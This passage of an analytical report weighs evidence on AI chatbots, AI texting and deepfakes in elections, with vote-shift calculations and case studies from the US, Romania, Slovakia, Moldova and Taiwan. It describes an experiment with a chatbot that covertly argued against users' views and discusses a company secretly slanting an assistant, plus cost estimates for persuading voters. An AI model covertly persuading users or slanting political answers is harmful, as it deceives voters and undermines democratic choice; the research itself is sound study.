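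| What changes | Red's lead in votes | Red's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among Red's supporters rises from 70% to 71% | 48,000 | 0.7 |
| Turnout among Blue's supporters falls from 70% to 69% | 48,000 | 0.7 |
| Undecided people who vote split 60–40 for Red | 40,000 | 0.6 |
| One Blue voter in 200 switches to Red | 33,600 | 0.5 |

Any one of these changes breaks the tie. If Blue had started 5 points ahead, all four together wouldn't have been enough.

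The first two rows involve no conversion, so the loyalty that protects voters from persuasion doesn't help there. A one-point rise in Red's turnout is worth as much as converting 24,000 Blue voters. So a campaign in a polarized country might use AI mainly to make its own side angry or worried. This might not work, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots had only modest effects on how likely Americans said they were to vote.

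Recent elections have been close enough for such changes to matter. Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 runoff by about 370,000 votes out of almost 21 million, so roughly 1 voter in 110 switching to his opponent would have reversed the result. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by under 43,000 votes combined. If he had lost all three, the Electoral College would have been tied, even though he led the national vote by about 7 million.

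The American example reflects the voting system as much as polarization. When a handful of states decide the result, a campaign needs to change far fewer votes and can concentrate its messages there. Proportional systems can also produce close results. In Germany's 2025 election, the BSW, a left-wing populist party, fell about 9,500 votes short of the 5% it needed for a share of the seats. With those votes, it would have denied the coalition that took office a majority. Affective polarization in Germany has fallen over recent decades, so a few thousand votes can decide a result even in a country that isn't split into two hostile camps.

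Hostile camps can also differ in size. Hungary was highly polarized in 2022, yet Viktor Orbán's party won by about 20 points. Polarization therefore adds to the danger mainly where it produces two camps of similar size, or where the electoral system turns a small lead into complete control.

Even in a close race, a campaign can't know beforehand whether the few votes it gains will decide the result. Suppose the polls suggest that the final margin could be anything from a 4-point Red win to a 4-point Blue win, with every margin equally likely. A campaign that shifts the margin by 0.2 points changes the winner only if the other side would otherwise have won by less than 0.2 points, which is a 1-in-40 chance. Close races also attract the most money and effort from both sides, so more of each side's effect cancels out.

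### Is partisan hostility as harmful as people assume?

Some political scientists doubt that affective polarization does much damage. Calianos and colleagues cite experiments in which Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) used several methods to substantially reduce Americans' dislike of the other party. None of these methods had a measurable effect on a range of other attitudes and behaviors that surveys had linked to that dislike. If hostility mostly expresses party loyalty, a campaign that makes people angrier may not change their behavior much.

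A newer study in nine democracies suggests the opposite. AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?* describes a survey experiment by Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues, published in May 2026. The researchers told a third of the participants that people on opposite political sides often have a lot in common, and asked them to name at least three similarities. This reduced affective polarization by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. These participants also became less willing to discriminate against political opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more open to compromise.

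Lars Erik Berntzen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous. The experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because thinking about what they share with opponents could make people more tolerant even if it doesn't make them like the other party more. Some participants may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

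The United States was the exception, because the exercise didn't reduce polarization there at all. Berntzen suggests that American hostility may have become too strong for an experiment to change, and warns against assuming that other countries work like the United States. But the game with the generous partner did reduce Americans' hostility by about 5 points, and they were still as willing to share false news. So a failure to change people's feelings can't explain all the American results. Hostility may matter for some outcomes, such as tolerance of opponents, and hardly affect others.

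Support for democratic principles matters most after an election. If hostility weakens that support, more people in a polarized country should be willing to reject a defeat when a campaign alleges fraud. The nine-country experiment didn't test this, and people's survey answers about democratic principles may not predict what they do when their own side loses.

### Chatbots can also make people more moderate

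An AI system can argue for the middle as easily as for one side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested this in two experiments with Americans. In the first, 811 people rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded everyone who chose 4. The rest talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes, and GPT-4o had instructions to persuade half of them towards 4.

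The moderating chatbot reduced ideological polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the control chatbot, and the effect lasted at least a month. The chatbot worked equally well on liberals and conservatives. People also said they understood the other side better, but most measures of affective polarization hardly changed.

The 20-point difference may overstate the moderating chatbot's effect. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their existing opinion, so some of the difference may come from the control hardening people's views. Measuring how much would require a third group that had no political conversation. This matters for the Princeton findings too, because a chatbot that mildly agrees with its users is more like Walter's control than like the moderating chatbot.

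The second experiment, with 838 people, was about whether to reduce immigration. Some participants talked to the moderating chatbot, some to a person who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind, and some read the same arguments as plain text. All three groups moved about 10 percentage points closer to the middle, with no clear difference between them. Some of that shift would have happened without any arguments, because people answer inconsistently and Walter had again excluded those who started in the middle. The experiment had no group without arguments to show how much. People enjoyed the AI conversation most, and it was the only treatment that made them see opponents as more morally similar to themselves, but it didn't make them more generous when they could share a dollar with someone who disagreed.

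These results show that AI conversations don't have to polarize people, but a party has little reason to pay for a chatbot that argues for moderate positions. Moderation could also make an electorate easier for the next campaign to convert, since more voters would be near the midpoint.

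## How much of the effect would survive outside an experiment?

Probably very little of the effect would show up in an election result. AI conversations persuade the people who have them, but few voters have such conversations outside experiments, and much of the effect fades within weeks. If a campaign's chatbot talked to a tenth of American voters and was as persuasive as the ones in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the campaign would gain about 0.07 percentage points of the vote. With the same reach in Canada, it would gain about 0.17 points, more than twice as much, but neither gain would change the winner unless the race was extremely close.

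### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second group used an ordinary version of the chatbot. The third used the ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

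Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert effect is so small that it could be chance, but the effect of the open conversation is too large to be chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might halve that difference.

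Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. People in a survey experiment have agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose, whereas someone who opens a chatbot to plan a vacation can change the subject or close the window.

The covert effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up. If one user in ten discussed it, and each moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average across the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. In that case, a covertly biased chatbot could have a larger effect in the last weeks of a campaign, when more people ask about politics. Another possible cause is that arguments slipped into ordinary conversations persuade much less than arguments made openly, in which case an election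 wouldn't increase the effect much.

The open conversation also had the advantage of coming at the end, so its effect had little time to fade, while arguments from the first weeks may have worn off. But even if only a third of the open conversation's effect lasted, that third would be more than three times the covert effect.

The experiment is a limited guide to elections because it covered a single economic policy and no candidates, and it didn't compare countries. Voters are usually harder to move on famous candidates than on policies, so the same chatbot would probably have shifted opinion even less on a presidential nominee. It might have had a larger effect in a young party system, where voters know less about the parties.

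A 1-point shift would still matter if a company caused it among all its users. If a quarter of a country's adults used one assistant and the company covertly slanted it on a policy, a 1-point shift among those users would move national opinion by about 0.25 points. That is more than most campaigns could hope to achieve with their own chatbots, because the company already has the audience. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asks how anyone could detect that a company had designed a model with an antidemocratic ideology. A shift this small would be hard to notice in opinion polls, so investigators would need access to the model or its instructions.

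### The price of a persuaded voter

A 2025 framework by Chen, Kalla and colleagues treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. To measure acceptance, the researchers ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower tuition at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that gain remained a month later. In the second, which covered three issues, real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people about as well as a newer chatbot.

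The researchers then estimated the cost of getting people to receive the message. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they also paid people $1 to take part. For comparison, they priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and unskippable video ads on YouTube.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
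|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper in the last column because of the assumptions in the column before it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

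At the experts' median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbots. Video ads are cheaper if they keep more than about 2% of their survey effect. The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside an experiment too. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta.

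The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 13 for earlier models. If the same share of that effect lasted, persuading someone with a chatbot would cost about a third less.

The larger problem is finding enough people to talk to. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, according to the 2025 study, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering payment sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is fewer than 1 in 100. Showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, equal to about 0.04% of the votes cast in the 2024 presidential election. Those people would have changed their view on a policy, which may not change their vote. Simon also sees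 getting people's attention as a bottleneck, and thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder.

### How many people ask AI about elections?

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election has already given it their attention. Estimates of how many American adults do so range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites those surveys and another in which 65% said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 42% of those users search for information with them. That is about a fifth of all adults, but it counts searches for any kind of information.

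Counting questions instead of people suggests that the lower estimates are closer to the truth. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, which estimated that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week. If Americans asked all of them, that would be about one question a week for every 400 adults. Even if no one asked twice, ten weeks of questions would come from only about 2.5% of adults.

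Figures for other countries are older and use different questions, so they can't be used to rank countries. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that in the week before the July 2024 election, about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories found that 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, and 15% of those under 25. These numbers have probably risen since.

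Asking a chatbot about an election differs from hearing a persuasive argument from one. The Princeton audit found only a slight slant towards the user's own party in ChatGPT's answers. A campaign can't give a general-purpose assistant instructions, but it can try to influence what the assistant finds when it looks up a candidate. The research NOTUS describes used Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign to study how Democrats could adapt to chatbots. If such efforts work, they could give campaigns some access to voters who would never answer a text message.

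### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried to start the conversations themselves, by text message. CBS News reports that an AI agent can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. According to Javaid, Convos, one company that sells the service, helped 10 campaigns in its first year and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. It had reached about half of that target when the article appeared.

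Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Javaid that the system opens with a sentence, an introduction and a question, then answers replies within 30 seconds in any language. Convos trains its chatbots only on material such as the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News. Voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign, so someone who ignores the first message could still ask a question later.

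Response rates were low. One vendor told Javaid that 5–10% of people reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which 1.7% did, and says that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 1 in 300 to 1 in 600 of the people texted. Vendors have an incentive to quote their best results, so 1.7% may be closer to normal, though it comes from a single campaign.

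Text messages also limit AI's main advantage, which is delivering large amounts of information quickly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers did. The paper attributed this advantage to the speed and volume of information. When the AI was limited to human speed and human-length messages, limits similar to those of texting a voter, coached human experts could match it.

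Contacting people with AI may also lose votes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, points out that most research measures how much people's views change when they have to listen, not whether they think the contact is legitimate. In their experiment, people viewed campaigns less favorably for using AI. The people who never reply matter here because they vastly outnumber those who do.

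Tadepalli argues that the midterm results show no sign of AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls are often wrong by several points for other reasons, and Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the ads. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because ads don't hold conversations with voters.

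### Putting numbers into the formula

The table applies the earlier formula for net vote shift to a campaign with no AI opposition. It shows the gain in vote share, in percentage points.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | American-type electorate | Canadian-type electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The calculation assumes that a conversation changes vote choice by 2.1 percentage points in an American-type electorate and 5.0 in a Canadian-type one, in line with the before-and-after changes in Lin and colleagues' experiments. A stricter measure of the chatbots' causal effect, half the gap between chatbots arguing for opposite sides, gives about 1.3 and 4.6 points. Using it would lower the American results by more than a third and the Canadian ones by about a tenth.

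The calculation also assumes that a third of the effect lasts until people vote. Lin and colleagues' American follow-up supports this, as does the 2025 tuition experiment, where the effect fell from 13 points to 5. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% remained after a month. A campaign that waited until the last few days would keep more of the effect, so it could gain up to three times as much as the table shows.

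Finally, it assumes that the voters a campaign reaches are as persuadable as people who volunteer for surveys. People who reply to a campaign's texts may already support the candidate, in which case the true gains would be smaller.

If every vote gained comes from the rival, 10% reach moves the margin by 0.14 points in an American-type electorate and 0.33 points in a Canadian-type one. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, so a chatbot campaign for Trump with that reach wouldn't have changed the result. At 40% reach, the American-type margin moves by 0.56 points. That would have been enough for Trump to win Georgia in 2020, but not for Harris to win Wisconsin in 2024, where Trump won by about 0.9 points.

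Canada's 2025 election was less close nationally, with the Liberals finishing about 2.5 points ahead of the Conservatives. Even AI persuasion that reached 40% of voters would have moved that margin by only 1.3 points. But Canadians elect their parliament district by district, and after recounts the winners in several districts were ahead by fewer than 25 votes. A small national effect could have changed who won those seats.

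Poland's 2025 runoff comes closest to a national result that such a campaign could have reversed. Half the gap between the Polish chatbots on the runoff question was about 6 points. If a campaign reached 10% of voters and a third of that effect lasted, the margin would move by about 0.4 points. At 40% reach, it would move by almost 1.7 points, just short of Nawrocki's 1.8-point win.

No campaign has come near 40% reach. That would require openly persuasive conversations with as many people as use AI for election information by the highest American estimate, and most of those people were looking something up. A company could reach them covertly, but if covert persuasion kept only a tenth of the effect, as in Kalla's experiment, the American-type gain at 40% reach would fall from 0.28 points to about 0.03.

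The texting campaign with the 1.7% reply rate is a more realistic case. If it texted 100,000 American voters, 1,700 would reply. If all of them moved as far as the American participants did, the campaign would gain about 36 votes, of which 12 would last. If even 1 in 5,000 of the 98,300 people who didn't reply turned against the candidate because of the text, the campaign would lose about 20 votes, more than the 12 lasting votes it gained.

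Under the same assumptions, and at Chen and colleagues' cost per conversation, each persuaded vote that lasts would cost about $340 to $530 in an American-type presidential race and $140 to $220 in a Canadian-type one. The $48 to $74 range applies to a policy question on which people are much easier to persuade.

### When both sides use AI

If two campaigns reach equal shares of voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their gains cancel out, so how easily voters are persuaded matters only when one side has an advantage. If one campaign reaches 15% of voters and the other 10%, the first gains a net 0.04 points in the American-type electorate and 0.08 in the Canadian-type one.

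At $3.68 per conversation, talking to a tenth of the 155 million Americans who voted in 2024 would cost about $57 million. A campaign that did this alone would gain about 109,000 votes. If both campaigns did it, they would spend $114 million for no net change. Both may still spend the money, because a campaign that stops while its rival continues loses votes.

Small parties could lose votes even when the two largest parties' chatbots cancel each other out. Suppose two parties have 40% of the vote each and a third has 20%. Each large party's chatbot reaches a tenth of all voters and wins over 8% of those who don't already support it, and a third of these stay persuaded. The large parties trade equal numbers of voters, but each also takes about 0.05 points from the small party, which has no chatbot and so loses about 0.1 points in total. Losing so few votes rarely matters to a party with 20%,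 but it could matter to a party close to the minimum share needed to enter parliament.

These sums treat each conversation as independent. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, each person talked to only one chatbot, so it doesn't show what happens when a voter talks to chatbots from both sides. The second chatbot might reverse the first one's effect. Or it might have less effect because the voter has already heard many of the facts, which would leave an advantage for the side that reached people first.

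### Why reach differs between countries

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a conversation changes about 2.4 times as many votes in Canada as in the United States. If American campaigns reached 2.4 times as many voters as Canadian campaigns, the two electorates would be equally vulnerable. That is possible because American campaigns have unusually good access to voters, including lists they can buy that match registered voters to phone numbers and often to party registration. European Union data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive information, which makes such lists much harder to compile and use.

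Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the European Union in October 2025, as new EU rules on political advertising took effect. A Polish campaign therefore can't recruit people for chatbot conversations the way Chen and colleagues did in the United States. It would have to rely on its own contact lists, its website or volunteers. Poles moved more than three times as far as Americans in the experiment, but a campaign would have more trouble getting them to talk to a chatbot.

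Countries where few people use chatbots may be safer from a biased assistant but no safer from campaign texts, which need only a phone number. In countries like Brazil, where most people already use a messaging app to talk to businesses, a campaign chatbot may seem more normal than it does to Americans.

**Campaign money** matters less when few people accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot. American federal elections in 2024 cost about $16 billion, while British law limited each party's national campaign that year to about £34 million. But if British voters had responded to ads as Americans did on Meta, fewer than 1% of the 48 million registered voters would have talked to the chatbot. Those roughly 430,000 conversations would have cost under $2 million, which even a small party could have paid. Chatbots might therefore weaken the advantage of wealthy parties where response rates are this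 low. Money matters more if larger payments can bring in people who would otherwise ignore the invitation.

**News media** influence how far opposing messages cancel a chatbot's effect. Where most people share a few trusted news sources, as in the countries that Humprecht and colleagues class as resilient, a correction has a good chance of reaching those who heard the false claim. Americans are harder to persuade in a single conversation, but their news audiences are fragmented, so a false claim that does persuade them may meet less opposition afterwards.

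Journalists have a harder time rebutting a chatbot's claims than an ad's because chatbot conversations are private. Ten thousand conversations like the most persuasive ones in the British experiments would contain about 68,000 inaccurate claims, and fact-checkers would see them only if the campaign or the voters shared the transcripts.

Small languages used to offer some protection, because a campaign needed people who could write well in them. AI has weakened that protection. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were as persuasive in Poland as in Canada, but Polish is a major language, and chatbots may not be as persuasive in Estonian or Icelandic. Small language communities also have fewer journalists and fact-checkers, so a fluent campaign would meet less resistance there. Its total effect would still depend on how many people replied.

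Rules on chatbots vary as well. In 2024 Brazil's electoral court prohibited campaign chatbots from simulating a conversation with a candidate or any other real person. The EU's AI Act classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Some rules require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but this probably does little to reduce persuasion. In the 2025 tuition experiment, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. Warnings that a chatbot was biased against the user's party reduced its effect, so a rule requiring chatbots to name the campaign behind them would probably protect voters more.

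## What have influence campaigns in real elections achieved?

Influence campaigns have reached millions of voters, and one led a Romanian court to annul a presidential election, but nobody has shown that such a campaign changed who won. The best estimate comes from the 2016 American election, where researchers found no measurable effect on votes. In other elections, researchers had nothing to compare the result with, so they can't separate the campaign's effect from that of inflation, corruption or distrust of the old parties. AI played a small part in most of these campaigns, and none is known to have relied on persuasive chatbots like those in the experiments.

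### The United States, 2016

In 2016 the United States had two evenly matched camps and a very stable party system, with volatility of about 4 since the previous presidential election. Donald Trump won Wisconsin by only 0.77 percentage points. The Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Investigators and researchers generally agree that it wanted to help Trump, either by winning people over or by getting disaffected liberals to back a minor candidate or stay home. It ran these accounts before generative AI could write convincing posts.

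Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1% of participants accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, though the typical participant's feed contained none. The average feed also contained 35 posts a day from politicians and 106 from national news media.

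Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts reached participants through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, which probably explains why the posts were concentrated among people who already agreed with them.

The researchers then checked whether people who received more Russian posts changed more between April and the election. They found no clear link between receiving more posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's support among participants by 0.18 points, with a plausible range from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

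The study could have missed an effect of ordinary size on attitudes. It could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on nearly every question, but the typical article or video in Coppock's experiments moves opinion by only 0.1.

The result on votes is stronger. A gain of 0.78 points would roughly equal Trump's margin in Wisconsin, one of three states Hillary Clinton needed, along with Michigan and Pennsylvania. But the 0.78 figure applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If they made up the same share of voters, the gain across the electorate would be at most about 0.16 points.

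The study was observational, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the researchers had no data on. It also doesn't cover Facebook or the theft of Democratic emails, which received far more news coverage than any tweet.

### Romania, 2024–25

Romanian elections used to be predictable. Soare and Tufiș (2025), in *Parliamentary and presidential elections in Romania, November-December 2024*, describe a small group of parties that stayed in parliament and took turns in government for decades. Their combined vote fell from 90% in 2008 to 61% in 2020. The two largest, the Social Democrats and the National Liberals, were old rivals but then governed together, leaving discontented voters with few alternatives. In a 2018 survey, 79% of Romanians said the country would benefit from a strong leader who didn't have to bother with parliament and elections.

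Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who praised Vladimir Putin and opposed aid to Ukraine, ran for president in 2024 without a party. He polled in single digits, skipped the main television debates and declared no campaign spending. On November 24 he came first with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a center-right mayor, took 19.18%, and the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff with 19.15%.

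Much of Georgescu's campaign took place on TikTok, where Romanians spent about 32 hours a month, compared with 13 on Facebook. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes preliminary evidence that fake accounts boosted his videos and pushed him into TikTok's search suggestions. Influencers also promoted an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that they were paid, and money changed hands through the gifts viewers can send during livestreams. According to the Romanian news site Snoop, the National Liberals had paid for that influencer campaign, which ended up helping a rival of their own candidate.

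Romania's president declassified intelligence files on December 4. According to Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, intelligence agencies alleged in the files that 25,000 TikTok accounts became active two weeks before the vote and that one account paid influencers $381,000. The agencies suggested that a "state actor" might be behind the activity but didn't directly state that it was Russia. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) notes that the agencies gave no concrete evidence for their allegations.

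Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on December 2, then annulled the whole election on December 6, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the court cited undeclared funding, unlabeled campaign material and the improper use of digital technologies and AI. However, the methods that investigators have described don't need generative AI. TikTok's system for choosing which videos to show people may have been the AI that mattered most.

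TikTok found some of the fake support. The company first denied any covert interference, DW reported, while saying it had removed tens of thousands of fake accounts before the vote. It later said it had removed over 27,000 accounts run by a seller of fake engagement that had promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to The Financial Express' *Romanian voters again turn to TikTok for guidance*.

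Two criminal cases reached the courts in 2026. BlackSeaNews' *В Румынии судят спонсора пророссийского кандидата Джорджеску за подкуп избирателей* reports that prosecutors sent the businessman Bogdan Peșchir, whom they call the campaign's main hidden sponsor, to trial for bribing voters. They also accuse him of helping to finance more than 20,000 accounts that produced 2.1 million comments, according to the investigative news site VSquare. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) describes Georgescu's trial, which concerns an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment. Convictions could establish who paid for what, but they would not show how many votes the money won.

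### How many of Georgescu's votes came from TikTok?

Nobody knows what effect the campaign had, but a rough calculation shows how large it would have had to be to explain Georgescu's result. Suppose the campaign reached 60% of voters, and he would otherwise have won 9%, the most that "single digits" allows. By the persuasion-rate formula from the Russian television study, the campaign would have had to win over about a quarter of the people it reached who didn't already support him. That is more than any of the media effects in the earlier comparison.

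Getting Georgescu into the runoff would have taken less persuasion than creating his whole surge. He finished 3.8 points ahead of Ciolacu, so a campaign that supplied one in six of his votes would have been enough, if those people would otherwise have voted for minor candidates or stayed home. With the same reach, the campaign would have needed a persuasion rate of about 8%, close to that of Russia's NTV in 1999. So the online campaign probably didn't create the whole surge, but it could have put Georgescu in the runoff.

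Later results suggest that many voters already wanted a candidate like Georgescu. In the parliamentary election a week after the first round, AUR and two parties led by its former members won 31.8% of the vote, up from AUR's 9.1% in 2020. Romania held the presidential election again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from running. AUR's leader, George Simion, won 41% in the first round, more than he and Georgescu had won together in November (36.8%), before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan, a centrist. The rerun isn't a clean test of what would have happened without the influence campaign, because the annulment may have driven angry voters to Simion.

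Georgescu was also much more popular among young voters than old ones. He won 31% of voters aged 18 to 24 but only 8% of those over 65, according to figures from the sociologist Remus Stefureac quoted by RFE/RL. This could be because of TikTok, or because young people have had less time to become attached to the old parties.

The videos may have worked more by showing protest voters which candidate to unite behind than by changing opinions. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that after voting began abroad, TikTok users posted pictures of ballots marked for Georgescu, which may have made him look like the most viable protest candidate. Experiments in which one person talks to one chatbot can't detect this kind of effect, because it depends on voters seeing what others are doing.

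### Slovakia, 2023

Slovak party politics was far less stable than Romania's. Volatility between the 2020 and 2023 elections was about 40, and the government collapsed in December 2022. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted the government, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation.

Two days before Slovakia's election, an AI-made recording appeared to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discussing election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. It spread on social networks and by chain email, and some politicians shared it. Tens of thousands of people heard it, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). Šimečka and Tódová quickly called it a fake, but Slovakia bans media discussion of the election in the final days, which made it harder for their denial to reach people who had heard the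 recording.

Progressive Slovakia then lost to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, by 18.0% to 22.9%. Because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake. The exit polls are poor evidence for that, because they survey people who have just voted, after any fake recording has had its effect. The gap between them and the count therefore reflects polling error. A likely cause, according to De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, is that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

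Fico's lead was about 148,000 votes, so roughly 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico to produce it. If 100,000 people heard the recording, about three in four of them would have had to switch. The audience may have been larger, because nobody can count the people who received the recording by email or on Telegram.

A much smaller effect could still have changed the government, because Fico's majority depended on the Slovak National Party, which cleared the 5% threshold for seats by fewer than 20,000 votes. There is no evidence that the recording helped that party, but researchers who ask only whether it reversed the order of the top two parties could miss such an effect.

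*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording helped Fico by galvanizing disenchanted voters, though it calls its own analysis speculative. Turnout did rise, from 65.8% in 2020 to 68.5%, but a close contest between two very different leaders would tend to raise it anyway. De Nadal and Jančárik point instead to years of pro-Kremlin propaganda, historical sympathy for Russia, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and very low trust in the news. These made Fico's message popular before the recording existed, but they also made the recording easier to believe, so both explanations could be true.

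### Moldova, 2025

Moldovans are divided mainly over whether their country should move closer to the European Union or to Russia. In October 2024 they approved the goal of EU membership by about 10,500 votes, or 50.35% to 49.65%. The ruling pro-European party, PAS, had to defend its majority in the September 2025 parliamentary election.

Moldovan police said that before the 2024 vote, a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor had sent Russian money to more than 130,000 people. Ahead of the 2025 election, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network with links to Shor that offered recruits about $170 a month to post pro-Russian content. The BBC identified at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, whose videos had received 23 million views since January. Organizers told recruits to use ChatGPT to help write their posts, but not so much that the posts looked artificial.

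The network also paid people to conduct an unrepresentative opinion poll. If PAS had won by more than the poll suggested, the organizers could have cited the poll as evidence of fraud, so the campaign could have helped them even if it changed no votes.

PAS won 50.2% of the vote and kept its majority, with 55 of 101 seats. The main pro-Russian bloc won 24.2%. PAS's vote share fell only 2.6 points from 2021, but that doesn't measure the campaign's effect, because PAS might have done better without the campaign, or worse if warnings about Russian interference brought out pro-European voters. Moldovan authorities also barred two pro-Russian parties two days before the vote.

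The 23 million views amount to almost ten for each of Moldova's 2.4 million people, but they include repeat views, views from other countries and possibly views by automated accounts. A few heavy users may have accounted for most of the rest, as they did in the American study.

### Taiwan, 2024

Taiwan's electorate is among the least hostile in the affective polarization rankings, and the same two parties have dominated since it became a democracy. Even so, volatility in the presidential race was about 26 between 2020 and 2024, because Ko Wen-je's new Taiwan People's Party took more than a quarter of the vote.

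China opposes Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which had governed for eight years. Microsoft's security researchers reported that on election day, a group they link to the Chinese state posted fake audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, endorsing another candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and endorsed nobody. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI-made material to try to influence a foreign election. The same group used AI-generated news anchors and images to attack the Democratic Progressive candidate, Lai Ching-te.

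YouTube removed the Gou recording before it reached many people, so even a very persuasive fake would have moved few votes. Lai won with 40.1% of the vote to the Nationalist candidate's 33.5%. His party's share was 17 points lower than in 2020, but its two terms in office and a strong third candidate can explain the drop without a Chinese campaign.

### Why effects are so hard to detect

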